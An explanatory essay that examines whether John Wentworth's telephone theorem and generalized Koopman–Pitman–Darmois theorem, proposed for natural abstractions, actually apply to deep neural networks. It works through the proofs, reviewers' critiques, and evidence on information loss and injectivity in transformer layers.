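# Whether the telephone theorem and the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem apply to deep neural networks

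## What the two theorems were meant to do for interpretability

Interpretability is the study of which quantities a trained neural network computes between input and output, and what those quantities correspond to in the world. A large network contains billions of learned numbers that no engineer chose, so a researcher has to decide what kind of thing to look for. The concept "tree" might be represented by a single unit that switches on, a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, a probability distribution, or something nobody has yet described.

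John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has worked since about 2020 on a mathematical answer. In 2021 he published two results meant to supply much of it: the telephone theorem and a generalization (gKPD) of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem (KPD) of classical statistics.

### The hope

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different learning systems would learn to use. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world contains many of these and that most human concepts are among them. One reason to believe it is that people need very few examples to learn a concept. A baby learns the word "apple" from one or two, even though there are astronomically many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples, so something must narrow the options in advance.

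If trained networks use the same summaries, a researcher should be able to look inside a network and find them. Wentworth drew this conclusion in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, but only for researchers who have the mathematics and know how to use it. For him, interpretability mainly means matching structures in the network to structures in the environment, so researchers need a mathematical description of those environmental structures, which an English label on a neuron doesn't provide.

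*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), an outside review of Wentworth's programme, describes the hope that knowing the "type signature" of abstractions, the kind of mathematical object they are, would make them easier to find in a network. The review agrees that interpretability has to connect a network's internals to the world, but disagrees with Wentworth's view that the field neglects this, since working out what activations mean is already one of its core themes.

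One of Wentworth's examples illustrates the idea behind both theorems. Suppose someone records the position and velocity of every molecule in a sealed box of gas at noon, very precisely, to predict the gas's state at midnight. Collisions between the molecules soon make the record useless. For billiard balls, Wentworth told AXRP, the uncertainty in a ball's angle roughly doubles at each collision. Thirty doublings multiply an error by 2³⁰, about a billion, so a record accurate to one part in a billion is useless after about thirty collisions. The gas's energy, volume and number of molecules stay constant, and people describe a gas using these quantities or the equivalent temperature, density and pressure. The hope was that ordinary concepts similarly summarize the information that survives noise and chaos.

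### The vocabulary

*Mutual information*, written I(X;Y), is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits or nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An exact report of a fair coin flip carries 1 bit about the coin. A report that is wrong one time in ten leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits.

A *Markov chain* is a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In the children's game of telephone, for example, the third player hears only the second. The *data processing inequality* is the rule that information about the start of such a chain can never increase along it. Suppose a second messenger passes on the coin report and also errs one time in ten. The final report is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the information about the coin drops from 0.53 bits to 0.32,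 a loss that a third messenger cannot reverse.

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side of it independent of those on the other. The complete state of the sealed gas at six o'clock is a blanket between noon and midnight, because anyone who knew it would learn nothing more about midnight from the noon record. Nested blankets form a Markov chain, which lets Wentworth treat a physical system as a game of telephone. The messages are hourly snapshots of the gas, or successive shells of air around a hot toaster.

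In statistics, a *sufficient statistic* is a function G of the data X that keeps all the information in X about a parameter θ, so that P(θ | X) = P(θ | G(X)). Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021) uses the standard example of a sample from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The sample mean and sample variance together keep all the information in the sample about those two unknowns. The summary dimension D is the number of real components in the statistic, which is 2 in this example whether the sample has a thousand measurements or a million.

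An *exponential family* is a set of distributions whose log-probability is a dot product of parameter functions and data functions, plus a term in each alone:

P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp( f(θ) · g(x) ) / Z(θ)

Here Z(θ) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The normal distribution has this form. Its exponent, −(x − μ)²/2σ², expands to (μ/σ²)·x − (1/2σ²)·x² plus a term without x, so the data functions are x and x², and the parameter functions are μ/σ² and −1/2σ². For a whole sample the exponents add, so the data enter only through the sum of the x's and the sum of their squares, which determine the sample mean and variance. Exponential families in general have such a small summary. The classical KPD theorem states that, for independent, identically distributed data and under some further conditions, only exponential families have a summary that stays the same size as the data grow.

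Physicists describe exponential-family distributions as those with maximum entropy, or the most uncertainty possible, given fixed averages for certain functions of the data. For a gas with a fixed average energy, this is the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a molecular arrangement x is proportional to exp(−E(x)/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The energy E is the data function, or feature function, and its coefficient −1/kT is a Lagrange multiplier, the weight that enforces the constraint on the average.

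### A deep network in brief

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. The vector's length, typically several thousand numbers, is the network's width. A fixed number of layers, usually between a dozen and about a hundred, update these vectors in turn. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier token positions, and a small feedforward network processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Apart from that draw, the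 computation normally contains no deliberate randomness.

### The argument in two steps

The telephone theorem was the first step. It describes which information is preserved over long distances. Along an infinitely long chain of variables, the posterior over the first variable stops changing, and deterministic constraints carry whatever information survives. These constraints are quantities that can be computed from either of two neighbouring variables with the same result. In the gas, the energy is the same whether it is computed from the three o'clock snapshot or the four o'clock one.

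Wentworth was excited largely for computational reasons. He explained in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that directly calculating what one part of a system reveals about a distant part requires averaging over all the noise in between, which is intractable in general. The result can also be too large to store. In his example of a wooden chair, the joint distribution of fifty little patches of wood, given the state of some patches elsewhere, would need a table with 10⁵⁰ entries if each patch had ten possible states. Searching for deterministic constraints replaces the averaging with equation-solving, which is still hard but much easier. The functions that define a constraint are also compact, and Wentworth likens them to the "features" in a model.

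That leaves a gap. Suppose the energy of the gas is known. There is still a distribution over the possible arrangements of molecules with that energy, and nothing in the first step prevents it from being arbitrarily complicated. gKPD, which extends KPD to variables linked by a sparse graph, was supposed to close the gap. Where a small summary exists, all but a limited number of the variables must follow the exponential form. *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), Wentworth's fullest statement of the goal, gives the form he wanted for low-level details x_L given high-level abstractions x_H:

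P(x_L | x_H) = P(x_L) · exp( λ(x_H) · Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ) ) / Z

Each fᵢ is a feature function of one variable and its immediate causes in the graph (its "parents"), and the abstraction acts only through the multipliers λ. In the chair example, if every patch depends directly on two others, each patch's feature function is a table of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 numbers. The fifty tables hold 50,000 numbers, and the baseline distribution P(x_L) needs about as many again, so the total is about 100,000 numbers instead of 10⁵⁰.

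One reader questioned how the steps fit together, since KPD is about estimating a model's parameters from samples, whereas the telephone theorem is about predicting one part of a system from a distant part. Wentworth replied that if long-range correlations are low-dimensional, gKPD makes the whole distribution exponential apart from a few exceptional variables. He wanted only this direction of the theorem, from small summary to exponential form, because it would let a researcher store feature functions and Lagrange multipliers instead of whole distributions. When asked whether agents might then reason with exponential models alone, he answered that these models should lose no generality for information at a distance in large complex systems, which he hoped to show.

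gKPD assumes that the summary is small. Some other argument has to show this, because gKPD does not rule out high-dimensional correlations, as Wentworth said in the same exchange. He suggested that a system might have only a few deterministic constraints, or that a large flow of information in one direction might limit the flow in the others, but neither suggestion was a theorem. Without a small summary, the exponential form places almost no restriction on the distributions, because any family of distributions over k states with no zero probabilities fits it if each state gets its own feature. When Wentworth called the existence of low-dimensional summaries at a distance "basically proven", Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theorems had not addressed dimension.

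The link between the steps has not held up either. *Maxent and Abstractions* gives two partial arguments for it. The first is that each step along a chain averages the posteriors from the step before, and averaging tends to raise entropy, so one might expect everything except the conserved quantities to drift towards maximum uncertainty. Wentworth called this argument hand-wavy, though he had checked the result numerically on small systems, and it gives no reason for the features to be sums of local terms. The second argument applies gKPD directly. It defines abstractions as the information that remains when one repeatedly redraws each variable in a system given all the others, and it needs the resulting distribution to keep the sparse graph of the original system. Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of that property was wrong, and he put the chance that the whole claim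 is false at 80%. The error undermines the argument from gKPD to abstractions but not gKPD itself, for which they wrote out a formal proof with some technical conditions still to tidy up.

### From the world to the network

Both steps describe the environment. Applying them to a network's internals requires the further claim that training makes the network's internal organization mirror the abstractions outside it, which Wentworth treats as a separate, substantive claim. Good performance doesn't guarantee this, he told AXRP, because a system could encrypt its inputs, compute on what looks like noise, decrypt the result and still behave optimally. He instead expects the pressure towards robust solutions to produce this match. As of 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner knew of no theorem to that effect, and they considered the experimental evidence mixed on whether different networks learn the same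 representations.

A more direct route is to apply the theorems to the network itself, with its layers as the messages in a game of telephone, or its activations as the variables in a sparse graph. The assumptions then become claims about a particular architecture, which a researcher can check one at a time:

1. What does the telephone theorem establish in the infinite limit, and does any of it hold at a finite distance?
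2. Which variables in a network form a Markov chain, and does information get lost along it at all?
3. If it does, how close does a chain of realistic length come to the limit?
4. What have researchers measured about signals as they pass through many layers, or through many rounds of a model reading its own output?
5. Do the data meet the conditions of the classical KPD theorem, starting with independence and identical distribution?
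6. Is the network's graph sparse enough for gKPD, or do the exception variables, the ones it allows to break the exponential form, take up the whole network?
7. Do trained models in fact have small summaries, and distributions of exponential form?
8. Where the limits are out of reach, can a theory built for finite systems do the job? Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, propose conditions under which one agent's internal variables are guaranteed to be a function of another's.

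## What the telephone theorem proves

In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth wrote that the telephone theorem had been his main foundation for the mathematics of natural abstraction for about a year and a half, and he proposed a better foundation. The telephone theorem is true and its proof is short. But people, sometimes including Wentworth, have drawn conclusions from it that the proof doesn't support, and some of these are the ones interpretability researchers would most like to use.

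### The statement

Wentworth's post *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) concerns a Markov chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, where M₀ is the original message and Mₙ is the version that the nth player hears. He asks when Mₙ₊₁ can contain exactly as much information about M₀ as Mₙ did. His answer is that this happens only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ that meet two conditions:

1. fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1. This is the deterministic constraint.
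2. P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)), so the constraint carries everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀.

His example is the length of the message. If every player whispers something exactly as long as what they heard, the length is preserved to the end of the line even if the words change. The second condition excludes irrelevant constraints. If the third player adds a random serial number and everyone afterwards copies it faithfully, the serial number satisfies the first condition from that point on, but it carries no information about M₀.

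The result so far covers only exact conservation. Wentworth at first abandoned it because he wanted results for noisy systems, and exact equalities seemed to be a feature of deterministic ones. Two and a half months later, he noticed that the information about M₀ can't increase from one nested Markov blanket to the next. Since it also can't fall below zero, it has to level off, and once it nearly has, each step conserves nearly all of what remains. He concluded that, in the limit of a long chain, constraints of the form above determine which information gets through.

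The appendix to the 2021 post proves only the exact case. Leon Lang, later one of the programme's reviewers, pointed out in a comment that real information may go on declining slowly without ever becoming constant, and that the post had no precise statement or proof for that situation. *Natural Abstractions*, the 2023 review, supplies both; Lawrence Chan wrote the formal proof. In the review's version, for any Markov chain whose variables are discrete or have probability densities, there is a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, … such that:

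1. fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to some random variable f∞.
2. P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)) for every n.

Convergence in probability means that, for any tolerance, the chance that fₙ(Mₙ) differs from f∞ by more than that tolerance goes to zero as n grows. According to the review, fₙ(Mₙ) can be P(M₀ | Mₙ), the posterior over the first variable.

The theorem holds for any Markov chain, whether or not the chain describes a physical or causal process, so it makes sense to try it on the layers of a network. But to form a Markov chain, each message Mₙ has to include every route by which the past can affect the future. One reader of the 2021 post objected that ordinary communication often recovers lost information without every intermediate step carrying it, since someone who missed a remark can ask about it a week later. In that case, the speaker's memory carried the information in the meantime.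 If Mₙ leaves out that memory, the messages don't form a Markov chain and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### The proof

By the data processing inequality, I(M₀;Mₙ) never increases with n. Since it is also never negative, it converges to a limit, I∞. The information still to be lost after step n, I(M₀;Mₙ) − I∞, therefore becomes arbitrarily small as n grows.

The next step turns lost information into a difference between posteriors. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution Q is from another distribution P:

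KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For any two points n < m on the chain,

I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₘ) = I(M₀;Mₙ | Mₘ) = E[ KL( P(M₀ | Mₙ) ‖ P(M₀ | Mₘ) ) ]

where E is the average over the messages that actually occur. To get the first equality, consider what Mₙ and Mₘ together reveal about M₀. Since Mₘ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ, it adds nothing to Mₙ, and the total is I(M₀;Mₙ). The chain rule for mutual information splits the same total into I(M₀;Mₘ) plus whatever Mₙ adds once one knows Mₘ, which is the middle expression. That conditional information is by definition the average logarithm of P(M₀ | Mₙ, Mₘ) / P(M₀ | Mₘ). Mₘ again adds nothing to Mₙ, so it drops out of the numerator, leaving the expected divergence.

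The two error-prone messengers from the coin example give a check (worked). After the first report, the posterior puts 0.9 on the side that the messenger named. After the second it puts 0.82 there. Nine times in ten the second messenger repeats the first correctly, both posteriors favour the same side, and the divergence is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.82) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.18) = 0.121 − 0.085 = 0.036 bits.

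One time in ten the second messenger gets it wrong. The posteriors then favour opposite sides, and the divergence is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.18) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.82) = 2.090 − 0.304 = 1.786 bits.

The average is 0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 1.786 = 0.211 bits, which is the drop in information from 0.531 to 0.320.

The last step is to show that a small expected divergence implies that the posteriors are close. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence between two distributions is d nats, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(d/2). When the chain has only 0.0002 nats left to lose, the posteriors at that point and any later point therefore differ by at most √0.0001 = 0.01 on average. As the remaining loss goes to zero, so does this gap, and the posteriors converge.

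The bound covers every later step, not just the next one. This matters because a sequence can move by smaller and smaller amounts and still never settle, as the running total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The posteriors can't do this, because a shrinking amount of information limits all their future movement.

The argument subtracts one amount of information from another, so both have to be finite, an assumption Wentworth notes. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a discrete variable's mutual information with itself equals its entropy, but for any other variable it is infinite. An exact copy of a continuous variable therefore carries infinite information about the original, and the subtraction becomes ∞ − ∞. The conclusion can still be proved without assuming finite information. By the Markov property, the probability of any event about M₀ given Mₙ is the same as its probability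 given Mₙ and all later variables. This set of variables shrinks as n grows, so the conditional probabilities converge by Lévy's downward theorem, a standard result in probability. In practice, though, measuring the loss in bits by subtraction still requires finite amounts of information.

### The constraint is the posterior

The proof defines fₙ as the function that sends each message to the posterior it produces, although the 2021 statement might suggest a physical quantity such as a length or an energy. If Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ carry equal information about M₀, the expected divergence between their posteriors is zero, so the posteriors agree for every pair of messages that can occur together. This agreement is the deterministic constraint. Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives the argument line by line for variables with finitely many values. It also proves the converse,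 that if functions with the two properties exist, the step loses no information about M₀.

The second condition then holds automatically. It requires only that the conditional distribution of M₀ given Mₙ contain all the information Mₙ provides about M₀, which is true of any pair of variables at any distance.

In a comment on *The Telephone Theorem* titled "Uncharitable Summary", Lang wrote that the mathematics seemed "pretty tautological" to him. He read the theorem as making two claims. The first, a tautology, is that keeping the distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ) is enough to predict M₀ as well as Mₙ allows. The second is that these distributions grow closer together along the chain, because the chain cannot keep losing information forever. He added that tautologies can have interesting structure and that the proof had not been trivial to him.

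Lang's reading is hard to fault, except that the existence of I∞ and f∞ is not a tautology. He suspected that Wentworth wanted to replace the posterior with something more useful, such as the pressure of a gas or an average of many measurements, but said he had no idea how to find such quantities in a general system.

Suppose energy, volume and the number of molecules are the only things that stay constant in the sealed gas. Then the midnight snapshot affects beliefs about the noon state only through those three numbers, and different values of them lead to different beliefs. Wentworth points out that one may relabel the values of f in any invertible way, so the three numbers can replace the posterior. But physicists found energy by studying the laws of motion, and the theorem would have given them only the posterior.

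This weakens the computational case for the theorem, which was that researchers could solve equations instead of averaging over noise. The only constraint the theorem guarantees is the posterior, and computing the posterior requires that same averaging. Researchers can still look for exact equalities directly, and any equality that holds along the whole chain and bears on M₀ carries information to the end. But the theorem gives them no way to know when they have found every such equality.

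A posterior also doesn't reflect how hard it is to compute. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to apply but cryptographically hard to undo. The scrambled variable has the maximum possible mutual information with the original, so the step loses no information by the theorem's measure, even though nobody could recover the original in practice. Similarly, a network layer could preserve information in this sense but leave it in a form that no later layer can use.

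### No bound on the size of the summary

In the simplest chain, every player repeats the message perfectly. Then Mₙ = M₀ for all n, the posterior puts all its weight on the true message, and the "summary" contains the entire message. The theorem holds even though nothing is compressed. A working hard disk is a physical example. Its contents stay the same from hour to hour, so a one-terabyte disk has up to eight trillion separate bits that satisfy the constraint.

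The posterior can still take many numbers to describe after some information is lost. If M₀ has k possible values, a posterior over it takes k − 1 numbers to write down, and if M₀ is continuous, the posterior is a whole curve. For a toaster's temperature that curve might be a normal distribution, which needs only a mean and a variance, but this would depend on facts about toasters and air that aren't part of the theorem.

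Many readers have nonetheless taken the theorem to be about small summaries. One commenter argued that it explains why photographs occupy so little of the space of possible images. The commenter reasoned that chaos has destroyed most of the microscopic detail of whatever a photograph shows, so realistic colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, which consist of 12,288 numbers each, should lie near a set of much lower dimension. That may be a good explanation, but it depends on how much detail chaos destroys, which the theorem does not quantify.

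Wentworth encouraged this reading. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) rebuilt the theory around information that many parts of a system share, and returned to the first part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. This part says that for most physical systems, a summary of much lower dimension than the system can represent everything relevant far away. Wentworth judged that this was "now basically proven", provided that the proofs in the post held up and the loopholes weren't critical. In the same passage, he noted that he had not yet addressed the "dimension" of the summary. He also noted that deterministic computation "makes things tricky", which complicates applying the theory to neural networks.

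Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that dimension was the very part still to be worked out. They also noted that Wentworth had elsewhere cited the telephone theorem itself as showing that distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary. As far as they could tell, this was false, because the theorem applies equally to chains that preserve all information. The proviso about the proofs has also failed, because the first theorem in the 2022 post is the sparse-graph claim whose proof turned out to be wrong.

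Wentworth largely conceded the point in his reply to the review, saying he had been a bit overexcited and had claimed too much. Intuitions from physics had for a while led him to treat "deterministic" as roughly implying "low-dimensional", which in hindsight he considered "arguably not true in general at all".

The intuition that deterministic constraints are few comes from systems like a gas, which has something like 10²³ molecules and only a handful of conserved quantities. A gas has so few because collisions scramble everything else, and nothing comparable happens in a hard disk. The two sides differ little about the physical world. The reviewers strongly agree that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but they argue that the support for this comes from intuition and examples, and that further progress will probably come from experiments, so the theorems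 should count for little as evidence. Researchers have to measure whether a network's later layers keep ten numbers or ten thousand.

### Approximate constraints and partial information

Wentworth wrote in a later 2021 summary of the theorem that, in the long run, all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, and that only quantities exactly equal between two parts of a system can conserve it perfectly. However, information can survive a long chain without being carried by quantities that match exactly at each step. The 2021 post gives an example in a section on what Wentworth calls "the big loophole", where noisy copies of a piece of string multiply fast enough for their average to converge.

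A chain of increasingly careful messengers shows the same thing with a single bit (worked). Let the first messenger misreport a coin flip one time in 8, the second one time in 18, the third one time in 32, and in general let the nth err with probability 1/(2(n+1)²). Define the edge of a report as twice its probability of being right, minus one, so that a pure guess has an edge of 0 and a perfect report an edge of 1. A messenger who errs with probability ε multiplies the edge by 1 − 2ε. The edge after many messengers is therefore

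(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · (1 − 1/16) · …

The first n factors multiply to (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)), which approaches 1/2 as n grows. The probability that the report is right is 0.875 after one messenger, 0.833 after two and 0.8125 after three, and it approaches 0.75. At that limit, the report carries 1 − 0.811 ≈ 0.19 bits of information about the coin.

So about a fifth of the original bit survives an infinitely long chain, although every messenger sometimes errs. The posterior changes at every step, so fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) has probability zero for every n. "With probability 1 in the limit" means that the chance of the two posteriors lying within any given tolerance of each other approaches one. The reviewers warn in particular against taking it to mean that the chance of exact equality approaches one, since that chance can be zero throughout.

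The slogan "perfectly conserved or completely lost" is accurate only about the far end of a chain, where each step passes on nearly all the remaining information. It doesn't specify how much information remains by then, and it can be badly wrong about a chain's first thirty steps.

### No rate

The proof shows that the information levels off, but not when. The total loss can't exceed the information that M₁ had about M₀, so a chain that starts with 0.53 bits can contain at most 53 steps that each lose 0.01 bits or more. Those steps can occur anywhere in the chain. For example, a thousand messengers might repeat the coin report faithfully, and the next one might ignore it and flip a new coin. The information would stay constant for a thousand steps and then drop to zero, so even a long plateau doesn't show that the information is near its limit.

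Chan, Lang and Jenner count the reliance on infinite limits among the main gaps in the theory, and for a network with a few dozen layers it is the most pressing one. However, only the convergence result needs an infinite chain, and other parts of the proof hold at finite depth. If the layers form a Markov chain and the quantities are finite, information about M₀ never increases from one layer to the next, and the information lost between any two layers equals the expected divergence between their posteriors. Both facts apply even to a network with two layers.

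### One fixed target

In the theorem, M₀ stays fixed as n grows. Lang described this as varying the sender of the information but never the receiver. The sender is Mₙ, the variable someone observes, and the receiver is M₀, the variable they want to predict.

The theorem fixes one target and reduces ever more distant observations to what they reveal about it. Abstraction seems to need the opposite. A person looking at a chair wants to reduce it to a few facts that will help predict many other things, such as whether it will hold a visitor, what it will look like from across the room, and whether it will still be there next week. If someone wants to predict many different faraway things, the mathematics does not justify discarding any detail of what is nearby. Lang was therefore puzzled by Wentworth's claim that the results characterize most abstractions that people use.

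Changing the target can change the summary completely. Suppose a line of clerks copies a letter without error, and the letter contains a date and an unrelated sum of money. If M₀ is the date, fₙ is a belief about the date alone, even though the sum also reaches the last clerk intact. Choosing the sum as M₀ instead makes fₙ a belief about the sum alone. The summary also depends on the choice of chain, since different series of nested blankets around the same object can let different information through. The redundancy formulation appealed to Wentworth partly because a single summary would serve every choice of blankets.

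In a language model, M₀ could be the whole input text, the language it is written in, or the name of a person mentioned in the first line. Each choice gives a different posterior at the same layer, and therefore a different fₙ. The theorem gives no reason to pick any one of them as the abstraction that the layer contains.

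## Choosing the chain in a network and checking that it loses information

To apply the telephone theorem to a network, a researcher has to decide what the messages are. The messages must form a Markov chain, and some step must lose information, since one can learn nothing about abstraction from a chain of perfect copies.

Four obvious candidates for the chain are the network's whole layers in order, the residual stream at a single token position, the text a model writes step by step, and the path from the outside world through the data into the network.

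### Whole layers and single positions

For whole layers, let M₀ be the prompt and let Mₙ be all the residual-stream vectors after layer n, one for each token position. The next layer computes its output from these vectors and from weights that stay fixed after training, so the messages form a Markov chain. The message has to be the whole stream because each layer's output also depends on what earlier layers added. If a researcher recorded only what each layer adds, the Markov property would fail. No noise enters this chain when the model runs.

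Interpretability researchers often look only at the last position, because the model predicts the next token from the vector there. The sequence of vectors at that position across the layers is not a Markov chain starting from the prompt, because attention brings in information from other positions. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, each independently "yes" or "no" with equal probability, so that it carries 2 bits. Before the first layer, the vector at the second position encodes only the second token, which is 1 bit. If attention then copies the first token into that vector, the vector carries both bits. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase in a Markov chain. The extra bit comes from the vector at the first position, which this sequence leaves out.

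### Generated text and the outside world

Randomness enters a language model's output when a program draws the next token. Let Mₙ be the text after n draws. The next token depends only on this text, so the successive texts form a Markov chain. The individual tokens don't form one, because each depends on many earlier tokens.

As long as the program keeps the whole transcript, though, Mₙ contains the prompt word for word and the chain loses nothing. The chain can lose information only if something drops out of the message. This happens when the text outgrows the context window (the longest text the model can read at once) and the program discards the oldest tokens, or when each round passes on only its output. For example, if a model paraphrases a letter and then paraphrases its paraphrase without seeing the original, the theorem applies directly. Such a chain can lose information even without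 random draws, since the model may produce the same paraphrase for two different letters.

When M₀ is a fact about the world, it might be whether a tree stands in front of a camera, with the photograph as M₁ and a vision network's layers as the later messages. This is a Markov chain if the network gets information about that tree only from that photograph. When M₀ is a general fact, the network's weights can provide a second route from M₀ to the output. For example, a language model that completes "The capital of France is" gets the answer from its weights, which were shaped by earlier data about the same world.

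Noise enters this chain between the world and the data, because the camera blurs fine detail and a passing van may hide the trunk. Wentworth's example of shells of air around a toaster also belongs to this part of the chain. Whether more information is lost inside the network depends on the layers.

### When deterministic layers lose nothing

A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. If the map from prompts to layer n is injective, anyone who knew Mₙ exactly could in principle work out the prompt. The layers up to n then lose no information about the prompt, and the "summary" fₙ(Mₙ) is equivalent to the whole prompt.

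The layers still lose no information about M₀ if M₀ is instead the language of the prompt, or the state of the world that produced it. Since each Mₙ determines the prompt and the prompt determines each Mₙ, P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | prompt) for every n.

If the input is continuous, a network can preserve its infinitely many digits in ever finer differences between activations. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh, the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is infinite. If the input is discrete, the mutual information equals the input's entropy for all but a negligible set of weights. Training can't change the mutual information in either case.

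This point mattered in a dispute over the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that hidden layers lose information about the input over a long stretch of training, a loss they called compression. They estimated the information by binning, which means dividing each neuron's output range into intervals and recording only which interval an output falls in. Andrew Saxe and colleagues also used binned estimates in their 2018 study of the theory. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the changes in both studies' estimates had to be estimation errors, because the true information could not change. They recomputed the estimates for the 2017 network, whose input was uniform over 4,096 data points. As the bins shrank, the estimates approached the constant ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats.

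Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned curves do track clustering, the tendency of inputs from the same class to move close together in a layer. Whether compression appeared also depended on the activation function. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes work from 2019 that observed no compression in networks with ReLU activations. A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, so a ReLU layer can merge different inputs and lose information without any noise. A researcher therefore has to check whether a particular deterministic network is injective to know whether it loses information.

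### Language models and their prompts

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under idealized assumptions, different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position. That vector is a function of the full set of vectors at any layer, so different prompts almost surely give different sets of vectors at every layer too. Parts of a transformer can still merge arbitrary vectors. Layer normalization, for example, rescales each vector, so it gives almost the same result for a vector and its double. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the vectors that prompts produce, and there are finitely many prompts up to a given length.

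The proof begins with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the distance between their last-position vectors as a function of the network's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖ r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ) ‖²

With smooth activation functions such as GELU, h is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of hitting. One choice of weights that gives the prompts different final vectors is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, the researchers set the weights so that the final vector is that token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatched token into the last position.

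There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make any pair collide still form a set of measure zero, and random initialization avoids them. After any fixed number of training steps, the weights still avoid collisions with probability one. This is because, as Nikolaou and colleagues showed, a step of gradient descent is locally a smooth and reversible change of coordinates, outside another set of measure zero. It can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set of measure zero. Someone could still construct a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

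They also searched for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same last-position vector at any layer they examined. The smallest distance between vectors in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end, while the collision threshold was 0.000001. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3-1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again with no collision. These searches support the theorem's relevance to trained models, but they cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts and don't establish it for every prompt.

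Their algorithm SIPIT recovers the text. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed vector, then repeats this at each later position. Using the vectors from a single layer of GPT-2 Small, it recovered 20-token prompts without error in an average of 28 seconds each. But it needs the vector at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

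The main caveats concern training and numerical precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the result to each layer separately but noted that the guarantee about training doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates. Computers also store activations with limited precision, which alone forces some collisions at a single position (worked). The last-position vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which hold at most 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry up to 16.97 bits, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens can carry up to 4,000 × 16.97 = 67,880 bits. There are therefore more such prompts than vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. Most of those prompts would be gibberish, though, and the argument doesn't apply to whole layers, which store 65,536 bits for every token.

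The idealized result extends to the model's output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof, with the same caveats, that the next-token probabilities almost surely identify the prompt. If so, the model has lost no information about the prompt even after its last layer. The first large loss comes when the program samples one token and discards the probabilities.

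Once the first attention layer has made the last position's vector an injective function of the prompt, that vector determines the prompt and therefore every later vector. From then on, the vectors at that position form a Markov chain in exact arithmetic, but only because each one contains all the information in the prompt. If noise or rounding blurs the vectors, the position can again gain information from other positions at any later layer.

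### Adding noise or rounding

Adding noise is one way to make the layers lose information, so that the theorem has a loss to describe. Goldfeld and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron's output, both in training and when running the trained network. The noisy layers form a Markov chain, so the data processing inequality holds, and their mutual information with the input is finite and depends on the weights.

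They give a small example with one tanh neuron and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where only the input 3 belongs to the second class. Suppose the inputs are equally likely. If the neuron's four outputs are far apart compared with the noise, an observer can tell them all apart, and the output carries 2 bits about the input. If training pushes the first three outputs so close together that noise hides the differences, the observer can distinguish only the two classes. The information falls to 0.75 × log₂(4/3) + 0.25 × log₂ 4 = 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of the class label. Losing the differences within a class while preserving the label is much closer to what abstraction should mean than the perfect copying of a noiseless network.

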